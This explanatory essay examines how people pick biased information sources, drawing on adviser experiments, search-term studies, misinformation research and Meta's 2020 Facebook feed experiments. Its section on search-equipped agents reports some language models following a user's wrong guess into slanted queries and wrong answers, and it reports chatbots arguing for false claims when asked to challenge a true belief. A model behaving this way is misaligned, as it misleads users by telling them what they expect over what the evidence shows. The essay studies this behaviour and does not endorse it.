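Suppose a shopper wants to know which of 100 drinks are harmful. She knows that 30 are, but not which ones, so her prior that any one drink is harmless is 0.7. Without help, she does best by guessing "harmless" every time, which makes her right 70 times. She can ask one of two advisers about each drink. One works for the drinks trade and leans towards "harmless", so he is friendly to her prior. The other is a health campaigner who leans towards "harmful" and is hostile to it.

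Suppose first that both advisers distort the truth. Each always says his side is right when it is, and also says so half the time when it is wrong.

- The trade adviser says "harmless" about all 70 harmless drinks and, falsely, about 15 of the harmful ones. He says "harmful" about the remaining 15. If the shopper believes everything he says, she is right 70 + 15 = 85 times.
- The campaigner says "harmful" about all 30 harmful drinks and, falsely, about 35 of the harmless ones. So even when he says "harmful", the drink is harmless in 35 cases out of 65, and her best guess is still "harmless". When he says "harmless", she would have guessed that anyway. She is right 70 times, exactly as if she had not asked. If she believed everything he said, she would be right only 35 + 30 = 65 times.

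Now suppose the advisers never lie but sometimes withhold the truth. When an adviser's own side is true, he says so half the time, and in all other cases he says nothing.

- The trade adviser confirms that 35 of the drinks are harmless and is silent about the other 65, of which 35 are harmless and 30 harmful. After a silence, "harmless" is still the better guess, so the shopper is right 70 times.
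- The campaigner identifies 15 of the harmful drinks and is silent about the other 85, of which 70 are harmless. She guesses "harmless" after a silence and is right 15 + 70 = 85 times.

An adviser can improve the shopper's guesses only by sometimes giving her a good reason to change her mind. She already leans towards "harmless", so she needs an adviser whose warnings she can believe. If the advisers distort facts, she needs the trade adviser, who never calls a harmless drink harmful, while the campaigner raises too many false alarms. If they omit facts, she needs the campaigner, because the trade adviser never warns her.

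Real sources often do both, and readers may not know which kind of bias they face. Someone in this position can do well by asking both advisers and switching to "harmful" only if the campaigner says so and the trade adviser doesn't deny it.

| Kind of bias | Friendly adviser only | Hostile adviser only | Both advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting | 85% correct | 70% correct | 85% correct |
| Omitting | 70% correct | 85% correct | 85% correct |

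This rule resembles looking for the strongest objection to one's view and then for the best reply. It is right 85% of the time in both cases, but it needs a friendly adviser who sometimes admits that his own side is wrong. If the trade adviser denied every warning, the shopper would never switch and would be right only 70 times. A reader of arguments therefore has to judge both whether someone has replied to the objection and whether the reply answers it.

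### Choosing an adviser about a coloured ball

*How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) reports an experiment with 344 participants that tested whether people notice this difference. In each round, a computer drew one ball from a set of 20 orange and green balls, and participants guessed its colour. They knew how many balls were of each colour, and the more common colour made up 70%, 75% or 80% of the set. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers. A correct guess earned $10 if the computer later picked that round for payment.

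In six rounds, the advisers distorted the truth. Each always named its own colour when that was correct, and 30% of the time when it wasn't. In another six rounds, the advisers omitted information. Each revealed its own colour 70% of the time when that was correct, revealed the other colour 30% of the time when that was correct, and otherwise gave no answer. When the more common colour made up 70% of the balls, the better adviser made it possible to guess correctly 91% of the time and the worse one 79%, under either kind of bias. As in the drinks example, the friendly adviser was better when the advisers distorted the truth, and the hostile one was better when they omitted information.

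The design removes the usual explanations for selective exposure. Participants had no emotional attachment to the colour of a ball, especially as the likelier colour kept changing. They also did not have to guess how credible an adviser was, because they could see the exact probabilities.

Participants still chose badly. They picked the better adviser 64% of the time when the advisers distorted, and 52% when they omitted, which is barely better than chance. In two control rounds, where both advisers leaned the same way and one was plainly more informative, participants chose correctly 89% of the time, so most of them understood the task and wanted to win. They chose the friendly adviser in about 56% of the 12 main rounds, compared with the two-thirds that Hart and colleagues found. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but attachment and distrust may account for some of the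 gap.

That modest average conceals some very consistent people. Charness and colleagues compared each participant's 12 choices with four simple rules, allowing up to two departures. About 70% of participants fitted one of the rules, whereas only about 8% would have done so by choosing at random. Of those who fitted a rule:

- 35% chose the better adviser in both kinds of round.
- 35% always chose the friendly adviser.
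- 17% always chose the hostile adviser.
- 13% chose the adviser most likely to give a conclusive answer, which in this experiment was always the worse one.

About a quarter of all participants followed the confirmation-seeking rule, which was as common as the correct one. When Charness and colleagues required every choice to match a rule, only 31% of participants fitted any rule, but nearly half of those were confirmation seekers.

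Participants who picked the better adviser improved on their starting guess about seven times as much as those who picked the worse one. Participants who followed the correct rule achieved 91% of the possible improvement, while those who always chose the friendly adviser or always chose the hostile one achieved less than half.

Participants wrote advice for future players, and most of them could explain what they had done. Confirmation seekers often recommended the adviser who was most accurate about the more common colour, because that colour was most likely to come up. But they would have guessed that colour even without advice. People who always chose the hostile adviser often argued that they needed a warning when the rarer colour came up. They did, but they overlooked the false alarms. In the version published in 2021, Charness and colleagues attribute both rules to "fundamental errors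 in reasoning" about which source is more informative.

Two other results support that diagnosis. Participants took reasoning tests, including the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about how to check a rule. Of those who solved it, 51% followed the correct rule for choosing advisers and 12% were confirmation seekers, compared with 21% and 27% of everyone else. Confirmation seekers, like the other participants, also tended to give reports against their starting belief too much weight compared with reports that supported it.

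Many participants who chose advisers poorly could still make use of a good one. About half of the participants went on to a second stage, in which the experimenters assigned the advisers. Charness and colleagues used the guesses from that stage to estimate how well participants would have done in the first stage if they had always had the better adviser. By this estimate, confirmation seekers would have gone from 41% of the possible improvement to 77%. Choosing good sources for people may therefore work better than leaving them to search for their own, at least when they have no stake in the answer.

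People can also overcome a preference for friendly advisers when they know that a hostile one is more reliable. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) ran a similar experiment with advisers who sometimes gave false reports. Participants chose the friendly adviser about two-thirds of the time when both were equally reliable, but only about a quarter of the time when the hostile one was more reliable. In the latter case, when the colour an adviser didn't favour was correct, the hostile adviser gave a false report 30% of the time and the friendly adviser 70%.

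Participants chose the hostile adviser whether the likelier colour had a probability of 60% or 80%, apparently ignoring how likely each colour was to begin with. At 60% this was the right choice, because the hostile adviser allowed 82% correct guesses and the friendly one 72%. At 80% it was a mistake, because the friendly adviser allowed 86% and the hostile one only 80%, no better than guessing without advice.

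Listening to the more reliable source is still a reasonable rule of thumb, and in this experiment most people followed it and chose the hostile adviser. But they could see the error rates. News readers rarely can, and if they judge a source's reliability by whether it agrees with them, they will follow the same rule and choose the friendly source.

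## Search terms that lean towards the answer expected

People who use a search engine start selecting evidence when they choose their search terms, before they see any sources. Someone who types "nuclear energy is good" and someone who types "nuclear energy is bad" may both open the most trustworthy page on the list and still read opposite cases. Search terms that lean towards a belief return results that lean the same way, so the belief changes less than it would after a broader search. Leung and Urminsky (2025) call this the narrow search effect in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They tested it in 21 studies with 9,906 people in total.

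In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and future crime rates, and wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each search term from 1 to 7, and any rating other than the midpoint counted as slanted. The share of slanted terms ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. Their direction tended to match people's beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in slant associated with belief, which ranged from under 2% to about 12%.

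In the food study, 8% of people said they were looking for confirmation, and leaving them out only lowered the correlation to 0.31. In three other studies, between 5% and 11% said so. People may not know their own motives or may not admit to them, but the result fits Klayman and Ha's view that positive testing is a default habit. Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* misreported the result as 90% of people unknowingly slanting their searches, when most search terms did not lean either way.

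### Making people use a slanted term

Leung and Urminsky tested how slanted search terms affect beliefs by randomly assigning 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Random assignment makes the two groups' earlier beliefs similar on average, so a difference afterwards can be attributed to the search. In another study, 774 people read a reply from an early version of ChatGPT to one of the same terms. The table gives the difference between the two groups' beliefs as d.

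| Topic | Google | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Health effects of caffeine | 1.08 | misprinted |
| Bitcoin's effect on society | 0.69 | not tested |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.50 | not tested |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

The printed caffeine figure for ChatGPT cannot be right, because it is close to zero but the paper reports p < 0.001 for it. With about 97 people in each group, that p-value would require a d of at least 0.48. The chatbot's replies changed people's beliefs even though they acknowledged the other side. For example, the answer about caffeine's benefits also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

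The wording of a search term might influence people's beliefs directly, regardless of the results. Leung and Urminsky tested this by showing 251 people the same balanced page of results and telling each person it came from a search for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the results must have caused the earlier differences.

Another study came closer to an ordinary search. Participants chose a food or drink and wrote their own search term, but the experimenters' search engine secretly replaced it with either "health benefits" or "health risks" of that item. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the benefits rated the item 4.30 on average, and those who saw the risks rated it 3.62. The effect size (d) printed in the paper is implausibly large. For two groups of similar size, d is roughly 2t/√N, so the reported t of 4.51 with 674 participants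 gives about 0.35.

A single search could also affect people's choices. Among 346 students in a Dutch laboratory, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

### Why people's own searches have less effect

These experiments measure what happens when everyone uses a slanted search term, but most people don't use one. Leung and Urminsky tested whether people's beliefs about caffeine affect their search terms, and whether those terms affect their later beliefs. Their 751 participants rated their beliefs and wrote a search term. Half then searched with their own term, and the other half with "caffeine health benefits and risks".

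Among people who used their own search term, those who started one point higher on the belief scale finished 0.64 points higher on average. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of those points, or about 7%. Among people who used the balanced term, the difference was still 0.55 points. The balanced search therefore weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs by about a seventh, which was statistically significant but not by much (p = 0.029).

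An example shows how a large effect can shrink this much. In the Google study, people assigned to search for caffeine's benefits finished at 5.06, those assigned its risks at 3.51, and those given a balanced term at 4.43. Suppose that of every 100 people who think caffeine is healthy, 18 search for its benefits, 7 for its risks and 75 for neither, and that the 18 and 7 are reversed among those who think it unhealthy. This invented split gives a correlation of 0.22 between belief and search term, the same as in the full test. The searches would then leave the two camps (0.18 − 0.07) × (5.06 − 3.51) = 0.17 points apart, about a ninth of the 1.55 points between the groups assigned to search for benefits and risks.

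The narrow search effect can therefore be strong for the minority who type a slanted term but explain little of why beliefs in general survive a search. The 7% may be somewhat too low, because rating a few typed words only roughly measures how slanted the results were. But most of the persistence remained when everybody used the same balanced term. Some of that persistence may be reasonable, since one page of search results shouldn't overturn a view based on years of reading or experience. Some may come from how people choose among the results and judge what they read.

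Records of real searches also suggest that the choice among results matters. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The extension saved about 330,000 pages of Google results as participants saw them, along with the links they followed and the other sites they visited. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

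| Difference between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in the results Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they followed from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites they visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups only slightly different results. In 2020 the difference was comparable to the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Search terms and characteristics such as age largely explained it, which is evidence against a filter bubble, where personalising algorithms narrow the information people see. This doesn't count against the narrow search effect, which works through search terms and needs no personalisation, but that effect can't have been large here because there was little difference to explain.

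Robertson and colleagues found that strong Republicans followed more right-leaning links than independents did, even after accounting for the search terms people used. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents in the links they followed, though they visited more left-leaning news overall. The researchers scored whole websites, so they would have missed two people finding opposite articles on the same site. They also covered only desktop computers and the first page of results.

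Skill may also affect which pages people open. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* (2021), participants with a negative bias and a low score for health information literacy opened pages that contradicted their beliefs less often than an unbiased group did, while those with a high score opened such pages more often. Beliefs changed little during the task in either group.

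### Prompting the user or changing the results

Searching again may not correct a one-sided first search. Leung and Urminsky asked half of a group of 130 people to run a second search about caffeine. Final beliefs correlated with initial beliefs at 0.73 among those asked to search again and at 0.58 among those who searched once. The difference was not significant, but if a second search helped, the correlation should have been lower, not higher. Participants chose the second term themselves, so they could repeat the slant of the first.

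Asking people to think about the opposite search term worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for caffeine's benefits or its risks, and asked how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the other term. When the question came after they had given their final opinion, the two groups ended up 1.67 points apart. When it came before the search, the gap was 0.87 points, about half as large. Participants only had to imagine the other results, and the study did not test the effect of reading them.

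The remaining studies changed what users received. In the largest search-engine study, 770 people looked up how thinking abilities change with age. Half saw the results for their own term, and half saw a mixture of positive and negative results. Those who saw the mixture ended up more positive about ageing (3.88 against 3.28). In a study of 793 people, a chatbot told to give a balanced answer had a similar effect, compared with one that gave the most relevant answer at the same length (3.98 against 3.40). For caffeine, alternating the results for a person's own term with those for a balanced term raised the average from 4.22 to 4.72. In each study, participants found the broader results about as useful and relevant as the narrower ones.

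Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the results works better than prompting the user, which is plausible because it requires no effort or self-awareness from the user. But these averages are weak evidence that broader results reduce the influence of earlier beliefs. If slanted search terms were the only problem, broader results should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic, and the average might hardly change. Instead, it rose each time. A more likely explanation is that ordinary results on these topics lean negative for nearly everyone. Leung and Urminsky found this lean in results for the most popular caffeine searches, and people who saw results for their own terms ended up about as negative as those who saw only risks. The best evidence on earlier beliefs is the full test with 751 people, where the balanced term made a small difference.

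### Whether the new beliefs are more accurate

None of the 21 studies scored beliefs against a right answer, and for some topics, such as future gas prices, no right answer existed yet. A balanced search that changes a belief does not necessarily make it more accurate, because giving both sides equal space can misrepresent evidence that mostly supports one side, as with the ten coffee studies. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader search results could also introduce some people to misinformation, such as the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, though they would dilute it for people who were already finding it.

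Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, measured how accurately people judged popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online before judging made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

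In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". Searching had about the same effect three to six months after publication, when there had been time for fact-checks to appear, and for articles about COVID-19, a subject reliable outlets covered heavily.

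The fifth experiment recorded the search results. Among people who searched about false articles, 38% got at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues did not assign people to reliable or unreliable results, so some other difference between these people might explain the pattern.

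Search terms again affected the results. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's own headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Excluding the original article, the figures were 57% and 18%. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". No search for "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches with the full phrase did. Reliable outlets were unlikely to use the phrase, so searching for it mostly returned pages that repeated the claim. Searchers who copied the article's words could get these results even if they did not believe it.

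Searching also increased belief in true news. In the fifth experiment, people who searched were 15 points more likely to rate a true article as true, and 10.7 points more likely to believe a false one. If believing a false article does as much harm as believing a true one does good, searching is worthwhile when t, the share of true articles among those a person checks, satisfies

15 × t > 10.7 × (1 − t)

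which means t above about 42%. In the second experiment, where people had already made a judgement, searching added only 2.1 points for true articles and 7.1 for false ones, so the threshold rises to about 77%. Most news that people read is true, but they may be more likely to check the stories they doubt, and the share of true ones among those could be much lower.

Online search can sometimes correct false beliefs. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (2021) reports that it reduced belief in misinformation about South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, who are Koreans living in Japan. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to search for support for it. However, the searches also made participants feel more negative towards both groups.

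These opposite results probably depend on what information was available. Even a biased searcher may come across good corrections if they exist and rank highly, but when a claim is new and only unreliable sites discuss it, a sincere attempt to check it can leave the searcher more misinformed. Someone looking for the strongest case against a claim should therefore describe the subject in neutral words rather than copy the claim, and not treat several sites that repeat one story as independent confirmation.

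People who can check an answer do not always do so. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that was wrong about half of them, and a web search button. Some participants checked everything and others nothing, depending largely on how much they already trusted chatbots. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while visits to other websites did not predict accuracy. Participants chose their own sources, so this does not prove that a second chatbot is a better check than a web search.

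### AI agents that search for the user

Search-equipped agents are AI systems in which a language model writes its own queries, decides which documents to open and then answers. They could spare people from searching broadly themselves, but the user's guess may slant an agent's search as well. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this on 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the agents could not answer from memory. One question asked who had written the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In each collection, three first-hand records from the time supported the right answer, and three documents written later supported a wrong one. An agent that found both sets still had to judge which was better evidence.

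In one condition, the user added a wrong guess, said they were unsure, and asked the agent to check it. This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points for six of the nine models with usable results. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

The agents that did worse failed at different stages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed something very like the narrow search effect. When the user offered no guess, 14% of its queries contained the wrong author's name, and it found documents supporting the right author in 76% of trials. When the user guessed the wrong author, 79% of its queries contained that name, and it found documents supporting the right author in only about 21% of trials. Qwen3-Next still found those documents in most trials but often did not open them. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them, but in 45% of the trials where it did, it appeared to give the user's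 wrong answer anyway.

Xiao and Yu then added one of two instructions for some of the models. "Seek disconfirming" told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. "Read both sides" told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the resulting changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Lost after the user's wrong guess | Change with "seek disconfirming" | Change with "read both sides" |
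|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling models to look for contrary evidence greatly helped four of the five that the wrong guess had harmed, and helped them more than telling them to read both sides. The wording may explain part of the difference, because an agent that has seen only one candidate can obey "read both sides" without searching further. MiniMax opened contrary documents more often under the "seek disconfirming" instruction but still became less accurate, so finding the other side is not enough for a model that weighs the evidence badly.

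These comparisons were exploratory. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong author's name was bound to favour documents about that author. A modern search engine might do this less. But unlike in Leung and Urminsky's studies, every question in the experiment had a right answer.

A user's opinion seems to matter less when a model can answer from its training. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six language models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt stated a belief and asked a yes-or-no question. The questions came in opposite pairs, so a model that ignored the user's belief would agree with it half the time. Across the topics, the models agreed with that belief between 43% and 57% of the time.

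Explicit requests had much more influence. When the prompt asked for reasons and evidence that supported or challenged the user's view, answers went in the requested direction between 63% and 84% of the time. A model that always answered truthfully would again score 50%. The figure was 75% for the question of whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If the models always complied when the request favoured the true answer, they must have given the false answer in about half of the other cases. Some supported the false answer by switching to the geometry of curved surfaces, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees.

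Someone who asks a chatbot to challenge a belief will often get a challenge even if the belief is true. Because the chatbot is about as likely to produce one whether the belief is true or false, getting a challenge is little evidence against the belief. Only the arguments in it can be a reason to change one's mind.

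## Facebook and the claim that abundant media isolates people

In the Google records, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed more in the news sites they visited than in the ones Google showed them. According to a popular theory, choosing different sources makes each side's opinions more extreme and deepens its dislike of the other side. The theory holds that when people had only a few television channels and a local newspaper, they came across views they had not asked for. Now they can spend all day in an echo chamber, a setting where they mostly hear their own views repeated.

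In one version of the theory, people become isolated because they can choose among many outlets. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned in 2001 of a situation where "people restrict themselves to their own points of view". In 2007 the political scientist Markus Prior added that people who find politics dull can use the same choice to avoid news altogether, which leaves the news audience more partisan. If this version is right, people should sort themselves into separate audiences wherever there are many outlets, even if no algorithm ranks them.

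Another version of the claim is that algorithms isolate people. Eli Pariser argued in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* that websites learn what each person clicks on and show them more of it. If he is right, turning off algorithmic ranking should give people a more mixed feed. Under either version, the people who use the internet most should be polarising fastest.

The strongest form of the claim needs neither biased choice nor a biased algorithm. Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch (2023), in *Regular access to constantly renewed online content favors radicalization of opinions*, simulated a person who meets equal numbers of arguments for and against something. The person's balance, b, is the number of arguments they have accepted in favour minus the number they have accepted against. They accept a new argument in favour with probability

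1 / (1 + e^(−βb))

where β is the strength of their biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as sounder when it supports one's view. With β at 0.5, a person with a balance of 2 accepts 73% of new arguments in favour and 27% of those against. At a balance of 4, the figures are 88% and 12%. A small early lean therefore tends to grow.

The "offline" simulation had only 12 arguments, so the lean soon stopped growing. In the "online" one, the person met four new arguments in every round. Deffuant and colleagues measured extremity as the difference between the chance of accepting an argument for one's own side and the chance of accepting an argument for the other side. After ten rounds, it averaged 0.46 offline and 0.96 online. With β at 0.25, it was 0.21 offline and 0.73 online. The online figures rose further when the simulated person also preferred to read arguments for their own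 side.

This shows that abundance could make opinions extreme, but only if people keep finding arguments that are new to them and give the fortieth as much weight as the first. Much online commentary repeats itself, so real abundance may be closer to the offline simulation. Data on who reads what can test the more familiar claim that people no longer encounter opposing views, but it can't test this one, because the simulated reader sees a perfectly balanced mix of arguments.

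### How isolated are news audiences?

Gentzkow and Shapiro borrowed a measure from research on racial segregation, the isolation index. For each outlet, they took the visitors who called themselves conservative or liberal and calculated the conservative share. The index is then

average conservative share at the outlets conservatives visit − average conservative share at the outlets liberals visit

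It runs from 0, when both groups visit the same outlets in the same proportions, to 100 percentage points, when they never share one.

The index is high only when audiences are very lopsided. Suppose one news site gets 60 visits from conservatives and 40 from liberals, and another gets the reverse. Conservatives make 60% of their visits to the first site and 40% to the second, so the average conservative share of the audience at the sites they visit is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. For liberals it is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%. The index is the difference, 4 points. If the audiences split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90 instead, it would be 64 points.

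Gentzkow and Shapiro used browsing records from 2009 for online news, and surveys from 2006 to 2008 for most of the other figures. The table uses the revised results in their *Online Appendix* (2011).

| Where people meet others' views | Isolation index (points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Magazines | 4.7 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
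| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Work | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| People they trust | 30.3 |
| People they discuss politics with | 39.4 |

Conservatives and liberals were more isolated from each other in online news than in most other news media, as Sunstein had feared, but far less isolated than among their families and friends. The average conservative used news sites whose audience was 60.6% conservative, similar to that of *USA Today*'s site. For the average liberal, the figure was 53.1%, similar to that of CNN's site.

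Extreme sites existed, but most people made little use of them. More than 98% of visitors to the radio host Rush Limbaugh's site were conservative, but four large and fairly centrist sites received over half of all visits. People who visited extreme sites also tended to read widely. Limbaugh's online visitors, for example, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited *The New York Times*.

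The index can miss isolation within a site, because two people can visit the same site and read different articles. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked two days when nearly everyone was probably reading about the same event, the Virginia Tech shootings of 2007 and the presidential election of 2008. Isolation on those days was, if anything, lower than usual. A bigger limitation is that they were measuring visits to news sites in 2009, and many people have since come to get their news from social media feeds.

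The results for Facebook are different. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) summarises a study of political news seen by 208 million American users, which found segregation of about 35 points. This figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers inferred users' politics from their behaviour and left out everyone near the middle. But it is close to the figure for people's political conversations, which makes sense because a Facebook feed comes largely from users' friends and the groups they have joined.

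The same study found that the news Facebook showed users was more ideologically segregated than the news they could have seen, which would support Pariser. Solomon Messing disputes this in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. The difference appears when the researchers score whole websites but not when they score individual articles. Messing prefers the article scores because a site such as YouTube carries highly partisan material from both sides and so looks moderate as a whole.

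### Television, and who polarised most

Cable news had a low index in the table, but later research makes television look worse. *United Facts of America* (Aguiar, 2022) reports on a 2022 conference where David Rothschild of Microsoft Research said that television echo chambers lasted longer than online ones and were less likely to include any nonpartisan information. He said people online were "just cycling in and out", while partisan television viewers stayed month after month. Rothschild suggested that people online often find news through sites that mix headlines from many sources, whereas a television stays on the channel where the viewer left it.

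These findings are compatible with a low index, because the index averages over a medium's whole audience and does not measure whether the same people come back every month. A loyal minority could be very isolated without raising the index much. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of research on online platforms, also concludes that online echo chambers are smaller than offline ones.

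Polarisation has risen more among older Americans than among young ones, who use the internet most, which suggests that the internet is not the main cause. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that eight of their nine measures of polarisation rose more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39. In *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, they report that over about 20 years their combined index rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among young adults.

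This is strong evidence that the internet isn't the main cause, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. Television and politicians may have changed in response to what spreads online, so the internet could affect older people indirectly, and a comparison of age groups would miss that. The comparison also can't show what would happen if someone's feed changed, which takes an experiment.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

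Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, let outside academics run such experiments with its own researchers. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project, said Meta had still "set the agenda" in ways that made the project less independent, but he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

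Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American users saw. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers called a friend, page or group "like-minded" if it leaned the same way as the user and "cross-cutting" if it leaned the other way. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. Full echo chambers were uncommon, but about a fifth of the 231 million monthly users, or about 46 million people, got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

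Nyhan and colleagues then changed the feeds of half of their 23,377 volunteers from 24 September to 23 December. Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed, including posts about holidays and pets. The average share of like-minded content fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, a cut of about a third. Some of the content that replaced it came from the other side, but more came from sources that leaned neither way.

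Other teams on the project made different changes over the same months. One showed posts newest first, without algorithmic ranking. Another removed all reshared posts. The table shows how each change affected the mix of sources on Facebook.

| Feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |
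| Chronological order | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |

Replacing Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one is the most direct test of the filter bubble. People given the chronological feed saw a little less from both their own side and the other side, and the ratio between the two hardly changed. The ranking therefore added very little to the imbalance, most of which must have come from the friends, pages and groups that people had chosen. Pariser's mechanism may have influenced some of those choices in earlier years, since Facebook also recommends groups and pages.

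None of the three changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, which measured how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was less precise, at 0.056 standard deviations in the direction of more partisan answers. The researchers also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or low digital literacy, but none of the 272 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.

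One possible reason is that the volunteers still preferred sources from their own side after their feeds changed. They were more likely to click, like or share each of the fewer posts they saw from their own side, and less likely to respond to each of the additional posts they saw from the other side.

In a fourth experiment, researchers enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.030 among those who left Instagram, though neither result was significant after correction. People who left Facebook became worse at recognising real news events, by about 0.1 standard deviations. They may also have become slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation, but that result was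 not significant after correction either. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) report a similar experiment during France's 2022 presidential election, in which people who left Facebook also knew less about politics.

### How much the null results rule out

The experiment cut posts from like-minded sources by a third, but little of what it removed was political. The average volunteer in the control group saw 267 posts a day. For the median Facebook user, political content was 6.9% of the feed, and 55% of that came from like-minded sources. At those rates, a volunteer would normally have seen about ten political posts a day from their own side, and the experiment removed three or four of them. The true numbers were probably somewhat higher, because the volunteers saw more such posts than most users. They could also still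 watch television and talk to their families. The experiment is good evidence that this change to Facebook would not reduce polarisation, but a weak test of what happens when someone leaves an echo chamber altogether.

The timing of the experiments was also a problem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed while the experiments were running, to slow false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed did not report these changes. It had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one, which made the algorithm appear to protect against misinformation. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the experiment.

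By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for nearly half of the 41% reduction in untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed relative to the chronological one. Suppose the changes cut such content in the ordinary feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ordinary feed would have had 0.591 / 0.76 = 78% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, a reduction of 22% instead of 41%. The real figure could be quite different, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and most of the changes' exact dates are not public.

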